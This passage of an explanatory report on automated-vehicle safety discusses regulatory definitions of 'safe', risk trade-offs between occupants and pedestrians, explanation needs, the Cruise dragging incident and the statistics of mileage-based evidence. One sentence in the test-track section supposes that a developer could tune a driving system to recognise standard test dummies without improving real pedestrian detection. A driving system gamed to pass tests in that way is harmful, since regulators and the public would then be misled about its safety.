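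Both regulations contain unclear definitions. The EU text leaves the words "electric/electronic" out of its definition of functional safety. Read literally, functional safety would then cover every kind of malfunction, making the boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 less clear. The regulations' shared definition of unreasonable risk is ambiguous in a more consequential way. It calls risk unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. A statistician may add the risks to the two groups together, while a lawyer acting for an injured pedestrian may argue that risk must not rise for either group.

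The UK Act is the most explicit in treating safety as relative. A vehicle travels "safely" if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if the risk that it commits a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act also takes account of inconvenience to the public, which gives it a wider view than the other three texts. Nolte and colleagues judge it the most consistent of the four, though they concede that it is too early for a firm verdict. Its consistency is partly due to its lack of detail, since it leaves the details to a minister. The newer UN regulation of June 2026 also uses a human as the benchmark, and Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* summarises the requirement as "at least as safe as a human".

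### Where the German ordinance contradicts itself

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022) sets out how Germany issues permits for automated vehicles. Under §4(1), the federal motor transport authority grants an operating permit only if the vehicle neither impairs the safety and flow of traffic nor endangers anyone's life or limb. Under §6(1), the authority must revoke the permit if it cannot rule out a danger to life or limb. Nobody can rule that out for any vehicle on a public road, so Nolte and colleagues conclude that the text, taken at face value, prohibits automated driving.

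Other passages assume that some risk is acceptable. Under §9(2), which covers permits for a particular operating area, the vehicle must not endanger people considerably beyond the general risk of local traffic. Annex 1 requires test cases that can show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. The ordinance therefore gives manufacturers three standards: no danger, not much more danger than usual, and less danger than usual. Even within §4(1), one condition refers to a rule that requires the vehicle to weigh the risks to everyone affected when it plans a manoeuvre, while the next condition allows no danger at all.

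A German lawyer might reply that "endanger" covers only harm that is sufficiently likely, not every conceivable risk. That reading could solve the problem with §4, but it helps little with §6, where it is enough that the authority cannot rule out the danger.

Engineers who take the text seriously get stuck on ordinary design decisions:

- They cannot settle how fast to drive past a row of parked cars. A low speed protects a child who runs out but impairs the flow of traffic, and §4 forbids both harms without ranking them.
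- They do not know their target. A vehicle that matches local traffic satisfies §9 but falls short of Annex 1.
- They cannot tell whether the vehicle may cross a solid line to get around a broken-down van. German law requires automated vehicles to comply with traffic rules on their own. A human driver can appeal to the general duty of care and consideration, and a court may decide afterwards whether that was justified. An engineer has to program the answer in advance.
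- They may apply the wrong standard. Annex 1 requires a time to collision of more than three seconds at junctions, and lets manufacturers deviate if they carry out a state-of-the-art safety evaluation. It presumes that they have done so if they follow ISO 26262. But pulling out with too small a gap is a weakness of driving behaviour, which ISO 21448 covers.

The German Road Traffic Act requires the system to consider what is at stake and put human life first when harm is unavoidable. Nolte and colleagues think this might permit trade-offs, but they cannot say whether a court would agree.

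Despite the criticism, the version of the AFGBV in force since May 2026 still contains the contradictory passages. In February 2026, *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, proposed replacing the absolute wording in §4 with the absence of unreasonable risk. It argued that every activity carries some risk, as does doing nothing. A month later, the Bundestag passed the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), which amends the AFGBV only in §16, on test permits.

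Manufacturers naturally prefer a rule that accepts some risk. Bitkom is also inconsistent, because it praises §9(2) as a model for the new wording but asks to have the same clause deleted because it duplicates an earlier check. Neither Bitkom nor Nolte and colleagues show that the existing wording has kept a particular vehicle off the road. Bitkom also blames the slow move to regular operation on other obstacles, such as permit practices that differ between states. Even so, engineers should not have to rely on the authority to read a safety rule less strictly than it is written.

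### Harm without a crash

Koopman and Widen think that even the relative notion of safety is too narrow if a team looks only at net physical harm, meaning injuries added up across everyone. They base this on incidents on American roads, mostly from 2023. In San Francisco, city emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a number the fire department later put at 74. Many of these vehicles had not hit anything. Some had stopped, as their developers intended, because they could not handle a situation safely, and were blocking a fire engine. No case was definitively shown to have harmed a person, but a patient can die because an ambulance was delayed, and that death would not appear in the robotaxi's crash record.

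In the worst incident, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit her. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reduce risk, but here it made her injuries worse because the vehicle had lost track of where she was.

Koopman and Widen trace such problems to tasks that human drivers used to do without anyone writing them down. An automated vehicle has to cope with objects and events its developers did not foresee, and detect when it has left its operational design domain. It also has to fit in with fire crews, road workers and bus passengers, whom its developers don't control, and stay within legal and ethical limits even where breaking them might reduce the number of crashes.

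They therefore propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. A low total risk would be one constraint, and others might protect emergency crews or forbid the vehicle to break certain traffic laws. They also redefine risk as the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to stakeholders. For example, eleven of the 74 fire department reports came from the area around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Each incident might count as minor, but together they could be a pattern that residents and the city have reason to reject. The count alone doesn't establish unfair treatment, since the Tenderloin has some of the busiest emergency services in the country.

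Nolte and colleagues accept that safety involves more than injuries, but reply that existing definitions of risk already allow for this. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and objectives can include more than avoiding injury. Even the narrower definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51 works if a team extends "harm" to violations of what stakeholders value, such as mobility or obedience to the law. Nolte and colleagues also object to the new term "loss" because, in their view, it mixes harm with its later effects, such as public rejection of the technology, and complicates the vocabulary.

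Nolte and colleagues have a point about the vocabulary, but Koopman and Widen had anticipated the idea of rereading the old terms. The old definitions allow a wider view of safety without requiring one, and a company that wants to comply cheaply will choose the narrowest reading that a standard permits. Koopman and Widen therefore argue that a standard should state what it means. Nolte and colleagues' own review of the four bodies of rules gives this argument some support, since they find that the missing definitions leave it unclear how manufacturers should deal with anything beyond accident statistics.

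The two sides also differ on method, which matters more to a development team than which noun to use. Nolte and colleagues want developers to balance values of different weight against one another. Koopman and Widen want some limits that developers may not trade away for better results elsewhere. If a vehicle saves many passengers a little time but occasionally blocks an ambulance, developers who balance values could find it acceptable, whereas a constraint on blocking ambulances would rule it out regardless of the time saved.

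Constraints also have drawbacks. Each new one may increase the total number of injuries, and with enough of them no vehicle would ever pass. A team that counts every nuisance as a safety problem may also overlook the hazards that kill people. Koopman and Widen allow for this by giving some losses very little weight, but they leave others to decide which.

### Fewer injuries, different victims

Positive risk balance is the criterion that automated vehicles should cause less harm overall than human drivers. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 together with other conditions, such as a ban on choosing victims by their personal characteristics. According to Koopman and Widen, the industry usually keeps only the first criterion. They describe a case in which total road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. The invented example below is milder. It gives serious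 injuries per 100 million km on the same roads, and its four pedestrian injuries come from the braking calculation above.

| People seriously injured | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 7 | 2 | −71% |
| Pedestrians | 3 | 4 | +33% |
| Total | 10 | 6 | −40% |

The fleet easily meets the standard of a positive risk balance. It prevents four serious injuries for every 100 million km, and a city that kept it off the road would accept those four injuries to spare one pedestrian.

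A limit on shifting risk to others leads to the opposite answer. If no group outside the vehicle may become worse off, the fleet fails because pedestrians do. They did not choose to ride in it, and they gain nothing from the protection it gives its passengers. A defender of the fleet could answer that most pedestrians also travel by car and so benefit from the safer ride. That argument is less persuasive for children and for people who cannot afford the fare.

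The fleet fails an absolute standard of safety because it injures some people. Human drivers would fail it by a wider margin, so applying the standard only to the new technology keeps the more dangerous option, human driving, in place.

Developers can narrow the dispute by asking how much more a pedestrian's injury would have to count than an occupant's for the fleet to lose its advantage. If an occupant's injury counts as 1 and a pedestrian's as *w*, human drivers score 7 + 3*w* and the fleet scores 2 + 4*w*, so the scores are equal at *w* = 5. Anyone who rejects the fleet on a weighted total must therefore count an injured pedestrian more than five times as heavily as an injured occupant. Someone who rejects it because risk must not move to bystanders isn't relying on a weighted total, so lowering the total further won't change their mind.

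Suppose the engineers make the fleet brake earlier for pedestrians. Pedestrian injuries fall from 4 to 3, but other drivers rear-end the fleet's vehicles more often and occupant injuries rise from 2 to 4, bringing the total to 7. This version has a positive risk balance and leaves pedestrians no worse off than before. But it injures one more person per 100 million km than the original, and the team can't decide which version to build by collecting better data.

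A shift like this can happen unintentionally. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), most methods that plan a vehicle's path by minimising risk either consider only the risk from the vehicle's own perspective or assume everyone involved faces the same risk. A pedestrian clearly faces more risk than a passenger behind an airbag. Planning software that never calculates the pedestrian's risk cannot keep that risk within a limit.

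The result also depends on which drivers the fleet is compared with. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 industry white paper quoted by Koopman and Widen, uses the average human driver. UN, EU and UK rules refer to careful and competent drivers. If such drivers caused only 5 serious injuries per 100 million km, the fleet, with 6, would fail even on the total. These are rates per kilometre, so the number of injuries also depends on how far the fleet drives. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis may draw people away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. If the fleet drove over two thirds more kilometres than the human drivers it replaced, it would cause more serious injuries than they did, because 6 × 1.67 is slightly more than 10.

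### One word for safety and security

In some languages, the word for "safety" causes confusion even before anyone has chosen a criterion, because it also means "security". Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm an attacker may do to the system. German uses *Sicherheit* for both, as Nolte and colleagues note, and Chinese uses *anquan*. The two are related, since someone who breaks into a vehicle's software may use it to hurt people, but they require different specialists and evidence.

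Zhao (赵, 2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), gives an example from automated driving in which a safety case claims that the system has a countermeasure for every hazardous scenario its developers have identified. An attacker could bypass the signature check on software updates and install one that changes how sensitively the vehicle detects objects. This begins as a security problem, but it defeats the safety claim. If the Chinese documents use *anquan* for both the safety and the security problem, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis is complete, and not think to ask for an analysis of possible attackers or proof that the signature check works.

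Zhao, of Wuhan University, proposes translating "security" as *anbao*, a word already used for the protection of people and institutions, and keeping *anquan* for "safety". Laws and published standards would retain their official names. Zhao supports the proposal with constructed examples but does not measure how often reviewers confuse the two meanings. German uses *Sicherheit* for both, and writers can add qualifiers to separate them. The AFGBV, for example, requires a safety concept for *funktionale Sicherheit* and a separate one for *Sicherheit* in information technology. People tend to drop these qualifiers in meetings. A team that works in German or Chinese can follow another of Zhao's suggestions and put the English word in brackets at first use.

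### Four choices to write down

A team has to define "safe" itself rather than leave it to the regulator. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to define the criteria by which it accepts the remaining risk. ISO 26262 has engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability, and it prescribes measures to match, but it doesn't state how much risk may remain. This was good enough for driver assistance, because the driver could overrule the system and so served as the reference for acceptable risk. For an automated vehicle, the team has to settle four matters in writing.

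The team lists the people the vehicle could hurt, such as occupants, pedestrians, cyclists, people in other vehicles and emergency crews. It then states whether its criteria apply to all of them together or to each group separately. In the injury example, this choice alone determines whether the fleet may run.

The team needs to agree which harms "safe" covers. Everyone will include serious injury, but they may disagree about minor injury, property damage, broken traffic rules and blocked ambulances. For each harm, the team records whether avoiding it is a limit the vehicle must keep to or a goal that engineers may weigh against others. A lawyer and a safety engineer may well classify broken traffic rules differently, and it is better to find this out before the planning software is built.

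"Better than a human" is a clear standard only if the team specifies which human, on which roads and in what weather. The team chooses whether to compare the vehicle with the average driver, a careful and competent driver, or the usual traffic in the area, and whether to measure harm per kilometre or total harm.

Under MIL-STD-882E, a designated authority accepts the remaining risk. A company can similarly name a person to decide when two safety criteria conflict, preferably someone who isn't also responsible for the release date. That person's authority has limits. Salem and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as something society has to negotiate, and the pedestrians in the example have no part in the company's decision. The decision also needs a written reason, because the manufacturer may have to defend it again after release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025)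 notes that the argument for releasing a vehicle comes under renewed scrutiny in liability cases.

For the invented fleet, the agreed statement could read: "In this city, the fleet will cause fewer total serious injuries per kilometre than careful and competent drivers do on the same roads, and no group outside the vehicle will suffer more serious injuries than it does with such drivers. The vehicle will not delay emergency services more often than ordinary traffic does. The head of safety decides on conflicts and records the reasons." An engineer, a designer and a lawyer may each dislike part of that statement, but all three can see that a fleet does not meet it if it seriously injures four pedestrians and careful and competent drivers seriously injure three over the same distance.

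## Deciding who is owed an explanation, and of what

Once a team has agreed what its vehicle must not do, other people will want to know whether the vehicle complies and why it acted as it did on a particular day. Teams tend to call all of this "transparency", a term that covered several unrelated jobs in the Swedish interviews. The work is easier to plan by audience, because different audiences ask different questions, and some can wait months for an answer while others need one within seconds.

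| Audience | Question | Form of answer that helps | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tracing a fault | Which part of the ADS went wrong, and when will it do so again? | Sensor data to replay, with the output of each layer | Days or weeks, less if the fleet is still driving |
| Passenger during a drive | Is something wrong, and do I have to do anything? | A few words or a symbol | Seconds |
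| Passenger or victim after an incident | What happened to me, and who is responsible? | A true account in plain language, with evidence an expert can check | Days for the account, months or years for a claim |
| Approval authority or crash investigator | Is this vehicle safe enough for the road? What caused this crash? | Complete records with times, and a written account that includes the damaging facts | Months before approval, hours to weeks after a crash |
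| Owner | What does the car record, and who gets it? | A plain notice before the sale, and a copy of the data on request | Before buying, then whenever the owner asks |

Most of these times are rough estimates, but the law fixes some of them. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation normally gives a company one month to answer people who ask for their data.

Researchers have done the least work on explanations for the owner. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) notes that a vehicle's cameras capture faces and number plates, and that it is unclear how far the regulation covers fully automated processing of such data in vehicles. Methods for explaining a model's decisions hardly help the owner, because the owner is asking about the company's conduct.

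### Four ways to explain a driving decision

Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed 84 papers on explanation methods for automated driving. Some methods build the explanation into the model, so that a person can follow the steps from input to output. For example, planning software can simulate a few named manoeuvres, such as staying in lane or moving left, and choose the one with the best result. An engineer can see which options the software compared and why it rejected the others. Such methods suit developers and the technical staff of an approval authority, but they take a lot of expert knowledge to build, may not scale to more complex decisions, and mean little to a passenger.

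Other methods produce an explanation afterwards for a model that nobody can read directly. A heat map colours the parts of a camera image that most influenced the output. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, that imitates the complex one. Developers use these methods mainly on deep neural networks, which handle much of the perception.

Software can also give explanations in words. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a field study in which a driving instructor gave a running commentary in a research vehicle. The researchers used it to design software that explains what the vehicle did and what it would have done in other circumstances. People who judged the explanations found those about stopping and moving off more plausible than those about steering.

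Crash investigators, developers and victims' experts use recorded data. An event data recorder saves information when something like an airbag going off triggers it. A separate, always-on storage system logs interactions between the driver and the ADS. Someone still has to interpret the data, often with the manufacturer's help. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that both devices may hold too little to explain a collision or near miss with a pedestrian or cyclist.

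Messages on a screen or through a loudspeaker are for the passenger. They are usually based on the ADS's own interpretation of the scene, so they can repeat its mistakes.

### Why a readable explanation may be wrong

The people who judged the spoken explanations rated how plausible they sounded, not whether they were true. Kuznietsov and colleagues define an "explainable" system as one that supplies an explanation along with its output. The explanation may not reflect the chain of causes that produced the output.

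Each method that explains a decision afterwards has its own version of this problem. Developers can often change the features that a heat map marks as important without changing the decision. It is hard to measure how faithfully a surrogate represents the original model. Suppose a surrogate for a braking network consists of the rule "brake if there is a pedestrian ahead", and the two agree in 98 of 100 recorded scenes. In the other two, the network braked for a shadow. The developer is investigating those two scenes, and the rule does not explain why the network braked.

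Developers can partly check an explanation by changing the factor it cites and running the model again. For example, if the software attributes the braking to a cyclist, they can remove the cyclist from the recorded scene. If the model still brakes, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

Kuznietsov and colleagues also separate explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification gives reasons why the decision was good, but doesn't necessarily describe how the system reached it. That may be enough for a passenger, but an investigator should expect an explanation as well.

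### Do explanations distract people or win their trust?

The engineers in the Swedish interviews worried that explanations would distract people in the car, while the designers expected them to build trust. Several earlier experiments found that hearing the reasons for a vehicle's actions can increase trust, which gives the designers some support. The results of two newer studies are more mixed.

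*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues, 2025) began with a small workshop in which participants used sticky notes and drawings to design a car's display. They produced two designs, one as sparse as a satnav and another that showed everything the car was processing and what it would do next.

The researchers then recruited 206 licensed drivers online and gave each of them one of the two displays. The drivers saw computer-generated pictures of two journeys and read what was happening. On a highway, another car cut in dangerously. On an empty suburban street, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h, and the drivers could see no reason for it until a school appeared from behind some trees. After each scene, the drivers chose what they would do, from leaving the car alone to taking over.

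The amount of information made no significant difference to how people moved between leaving the car alone, staying alert and taking over. Differences this large would arise by chance alone about one time in three on the highway and six times in ten in the suburb. The traffic situation mattered far more. When the other car cut in, 28% of those who had been leaving the car alone took over, compared with 6.5% when the car slowed down in the suburb.

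This doesn't settle the designers' claim. Tanevska and colleagues asked about trust but did not report the answers, and a person may take over because a good display has shown them the danger. Participants also looked at still pictures, in the role of a driver who could intervene.

Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When 2Talk*, studied passengers who had no part in the driving. In virtual reality, 41 people sat in the front seat of a simulated Level 4 car and experienced six kinds of event under two policies. Under one, a recorded voice explained every event immediately. Under the other, it explained an emergency vehicle immediately, two less urgent events after 20 seconds, and the remaining three not at all. Participants rated each event from 1 to 7.

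| Average rating | Voice explained every event at once | Voice spoke selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Communication was appropriate | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Communication interrupted me | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| I trusted the decision to speak or stay silent | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Communication was useful | 4.51 | 3.71 |

The drop in interruption is the clearest result. The gain in appropriateness is less certain because it was only 0.59 points overall, and ratings can evidently shift by half a point for reasons unrelated to the message. For the emergency vehicle, both policies played the same message at the same moment, yet the interruption ratings still differed by a statistically significant 0.56 points.

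The engineers are therefore right that constant explanation bothers people, although delayed messages interrupted them less, with no significant loss of usefulness. But these passengers were not driving, so the study could not show whether explanations distract drivers. It also did not test Level 3 cars, where a badly timed message could delay a takeover.

The designers are right that people value the information. Participants found silence less useful, even when they could see the event. But more speech did not raise average trust, either in the ratings after each event or in broader questions about the car's reliability and trustworthiness. The average may hide differences between people, since those who initially distrusted automated vehicles rated selective speech much less favourably (the correlation between initial trust and the preference for selective speech was 0.79 for appropriateness).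 One participant wanted to hear about an emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too".

All 41 participants were aged between 19 and 30, and 33 had no experience of automated vehicles. Both studies compared more information with less, so neither shows the effect of giving none. They also used scenes in which the car had interpreted the situation correctly, so neither tested whether an explanation makes people more cautious when the car is wrong, which a team needs to know if it wants calibrated trust.

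### What Cruise did not tell regulators

The worst incident in Koopman and Widen's account happened on 2 October 2023, when a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Nobody was riding in the robotaxi, so a passenger display could not have informed anyone.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports. The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off to pull over, because its software had wrongly identified a side impact. It dragged her about 20 feet. A side camera filmed her feet and lower legs throughout, and remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, in time to see and hear part of it. The company had plenty of data, but its crisis team in San Francisco received no clear message about the dragging until 3:45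 the next morning.

According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) later filed, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met the authorities on 3 October. Staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". The video combined the views of nine cameras, one of which showed the dragging.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or said on 3 October | When Cruise disclosed the dragging |
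|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video that failed to show it | By sending the video that afternoon; in a written report only in November |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | No spoken mention; the two sides dispute which video it saw | In the full video, at meetings from 13 October |
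| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging | The same day |
| Journalists | A clip that stopped before the robotaxi hit her | Never |

Bad internet connections were partly to blame, but someone could have told the regulators in one sentence that the vehicle had moved with a woman under it. In notes for the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer had called the movement the "biggest issue candidly". Two employees recalled the presenter telling the DMV that the vehicle had gone to a "minimal risk condition". A regulator would know the term, but could not have guessed from it that a woman was under the car.

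The staff had also prepared an explanation in case NHTSA asked, and it shows that people, like software, can give a neat account that doesn't match the causes. According to Cruise's investigation report, it was that the robotaxi was allowed to pull over because remote staff had classed the crash as a minor collision. But Koopman's timeline shows that the robotaxi was already pulling over when the remote staff connected, so their classification can't have been the cause.

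US rules required, within one day, a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash, with updates after 10 and 30 days. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and senior staff approved it without adding the dragging. The 10-day update left it out too. The technical fault was not hard to describe. According to the recall document on NHTSA's website, the collision detection software could make the car pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

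The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Koopman argues that the poor disclosure, more than the crash, forced Cruise to shut down its operations. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the regulators. Its clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) points out that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

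### One sudden stop, five answers

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ even when nobody hides anything. A privately owned Level 4 car is taking a friend of its owner across town at 36 km/h. The wind blows a plastic bag into the road, and the car's perception system classifies it as a small child. The car brakes hard and stops after two seconds and ten metres. A cyclist close behind runs into the car and breaks her wrist. Moments later, the perception system reclassifies the bag as litter.

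**The passenger** needs to hear something within a second or two, such as "Stopped for a possible obstacle". "Stopped for a child" would be more reassuring, but false. Hamid and colleagues' participants preferred silence when the car slowed slightly in a video, but a hard stop is different. The next message has to address the cyclist and tell the passenger that the car will stay where it is and that help is on its way.

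**The developer** replays the recording and finds that the fault is in perception, not planning, because braking would have been right for a child. A heat map centred on the bag would confirm that the network reacted to the bag, but not show why it classified the bag as a child. Finding out may take weeks, because the developer has to change the bag's colour, height and movement in the recording, run the network again, and then search the fleet's data for similar stops.

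**The cyclist** should have a plain account within days: "The car braked because its software mistook a plastic bag for a child." The company's lawyer might prefer to write that the car braked to protect a vulnerable road user. That describes what the software was responding to, but it omits the software's mistake, which matters most to her claim. Her expert will also need the car's speed and braking data.

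**The authority** wants to know whether this was a single error or part of a pattern. It needs the number of needless hard stops per 100,000 km before and after the latest software update, and the company's plan to reduce them. A crash investigator needs timestamped sensor data, classifications and braking commands. A recorder triggered only by an airbag may have saved none of these, because a bicycle hitting the rear is unlikely to set one off. Developers therefore have to set the recorder to save data after a hard stop too, before the car goes on sale.

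**The owner** also has an interest in that decision. The stop made the car save video of the friend, the cyclist and anyone walking past, and perhaps send it to the manufacturer. The owner wants to know what the car saved, who can watch it and for how long. The owner might also want to delete it, but the cyclist needs it as evidence. One solution is to lock crash recordings until any claim is settled and tell buyers this before they pay.

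### Checking for a missing audience

A team can run the same exercise with a stop from its own logs. It gives the five questions to people who did not build the explanations and notes whether each person gets a correct answer in the time available. The person playing the cyclist should have no access to the company's internal tools.

The team's plans may reveal the gap sooner. If the only item under "transparency" is a screen, the team has built for passengers. If the list has only heat maps and replay tools, it has built for its own developers. Compliance documents will be of little use to anyone in the car. The choice of test participants can also reveal the gap, because good ratings from passengers don't show that an investigator would find the cause of a crash.

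It also helps to repeat the exercise with an empty car, as in the Cruise crash. The team traces what the remote staff would see, who would pass it on, and who would write to the authority. If the information appears only on a screen inside the car, the team has designed its explanations only for passengers.

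## Deciding what evidence shows that a vehicle is reliable enough

Even a correct explanation of one sudden stop does not show how often the car will stop like that again. To judge that, the engineers in the Swedish interviews relied on tests, and the designers relied on a record of driving on the road. A test covers only the situations somebody thought to include, and a road record reveals other problems only if they are common enough to occur in the miles driven.

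Test results are also weak evidence of reliability if the tests don't cover automated driving. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) noted that the US federal vehicle safety standards did not address automated driving systems, so a car could meet all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". Engineer A's confidence in testing bodies is reasonable only if those bodies test how the automated system drives.

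### Five methods and what each one misses

UN vehicle regulators recommend combining five methods. *Lessons learned and policy recommendations* (Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues, 2025) describes them for a European research project.

Simulation lets developers run the ADS through situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but a set of human crashes cannot include those that only an automated vehicle would cause, such as the Cruise robotaxi pulling over with a woman underneath. Simulated people also behave as the programmers expect, and running more simulated miles only repeats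 any error in that expectation. Somebody independent therefore has to compare the simulation with real driving.

On a test track, engineers test a real car with dummy pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles mounted on flat robot platforms that the car can run over. They can repeat a dangerous situation exactly and measure the car's position to within a centimetre. However, manufacturers know the standard dummies and often the procedures in advance. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a developer could tune a system to recognise these dummies without making it any better at recognising pedestrians in different clothes. Newer rules reduce the problem by setting requirements for a range of conditions and letting authorities retest cars already on sale.

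Road tests expose a vehicle to real weather, local signs and other drivers' bad habits, but rare events may never occur during them. A trained person is also usually at the wheel. When that person brakes, developers have to work out whether the vehicle would have crashed otherwise, so part of the result is reconstructed rather than observed.

In an audit, independent reviewers check how the company designed, tested and operates the system. They can discover that the company skipped a test or changed a pass mark. A hazard that the company never listed is much harder to notice, because the documents may be complete and consistent without it.

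Monitoring in service can reveal faults that take time to appear, such as a sensor that slowly degrades. But the public bears the risk while the evidence builds up, and the results depend on which events are counted. US federal reporting for automated vehicles, for example, covers crashes, so a company need not report a robotaxi that drives into a closed lane but hits nothing.

### How many miles without a death?

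Road deaths are so rare that even a large fleet must drive for a long time to provide evidence about how often it causes them. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculates how long.

Let *F* be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*nF*) when *F* is small. A death-free run of *n* miles rules out a death rate with 95% confidence if a fleet with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Setting e^(−*nF*) to 0.05 gives *nF* ≈ 3.0. If nobody has died after *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is therefore about 3/*n* per mile.

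American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the year that Kalra and Paddock used. To show that it does no worse, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death:

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275,000,000 miles

A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the fleet's true rate equalled the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and involve about 96 deaths.

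Professions choose different confidence levels. Medical and social researchers commonly use 95%, but the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components. At 50%, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough. Two engineers can therefore accept the same driving record but disagree about whether it shows that the vehicle is reliable enough.

### Is a year on the road enough?

Designer C asked for a year, but the amount of evidence a year provides depends on how many cars are driving. Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the 275 million miles, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

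Suppose 1,000 vehicles drive 50,000 miles each in a year, and nobody dies. The upper bound on their death rate is then 3 ÷ 50 million miles, or 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 5.5 times the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 58% chance of no deaths over that distance, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have about a one in three chance. A year without deaths is therefore only weak evidence that a fleet is safe.

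Injuries are common enough that a difference would show up sooner. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 38 over the same distance. If the fleet caused 19, the 95% upper bound would be about 28, so the team could conclude that its injury rate was lower than that of human drivers. Most of the arguments start over the assumptions behind this comparison, that the fleet drove on comparable roads and that injuries were counted in the same way for the fleet and for human drivers.

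The designers' instinct is still partly right, because a year of driving also exposes the fleet to winter, school holidays, street festivals and roadworks, and a team learns from these even if nobody is killed. The team could specify the variety it wants, such as 500 encounters with roadworks, rather than hope that a year provides it.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, which is the 82% reduction mentioned earlier. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles needed to judge deaths, but that figure assumes nobody has died in a crash with the fleet. It also uses a national death rate that includes freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has too few miles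 to judge deaths separately.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 159 of them, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no driver.

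Over about 50 million miles, the automated vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. This is a 68% reduction (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The judgements were subjective and Waymo supplied the mileage data, but different methods gave similar results, which makes the finding hard to dismiss.

The results for individual cities and types of road user are less certain because they are based on few crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than human drivers', based on two crashes. For cyclists it was 19% higher, but with only three crashes, the true rate could be anything from about 60% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. Waymo's own larger and later data show 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists. Nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, so fewer people could have been injured.

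Benchmarks for human driving can differ widely. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo weights its figure towards the busy districts where its cars drive and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the first benchmark and 76% fewer on the second. For a system with a smaller advantage, the choice of benchmark could determine whether it appears safer than human drivers.

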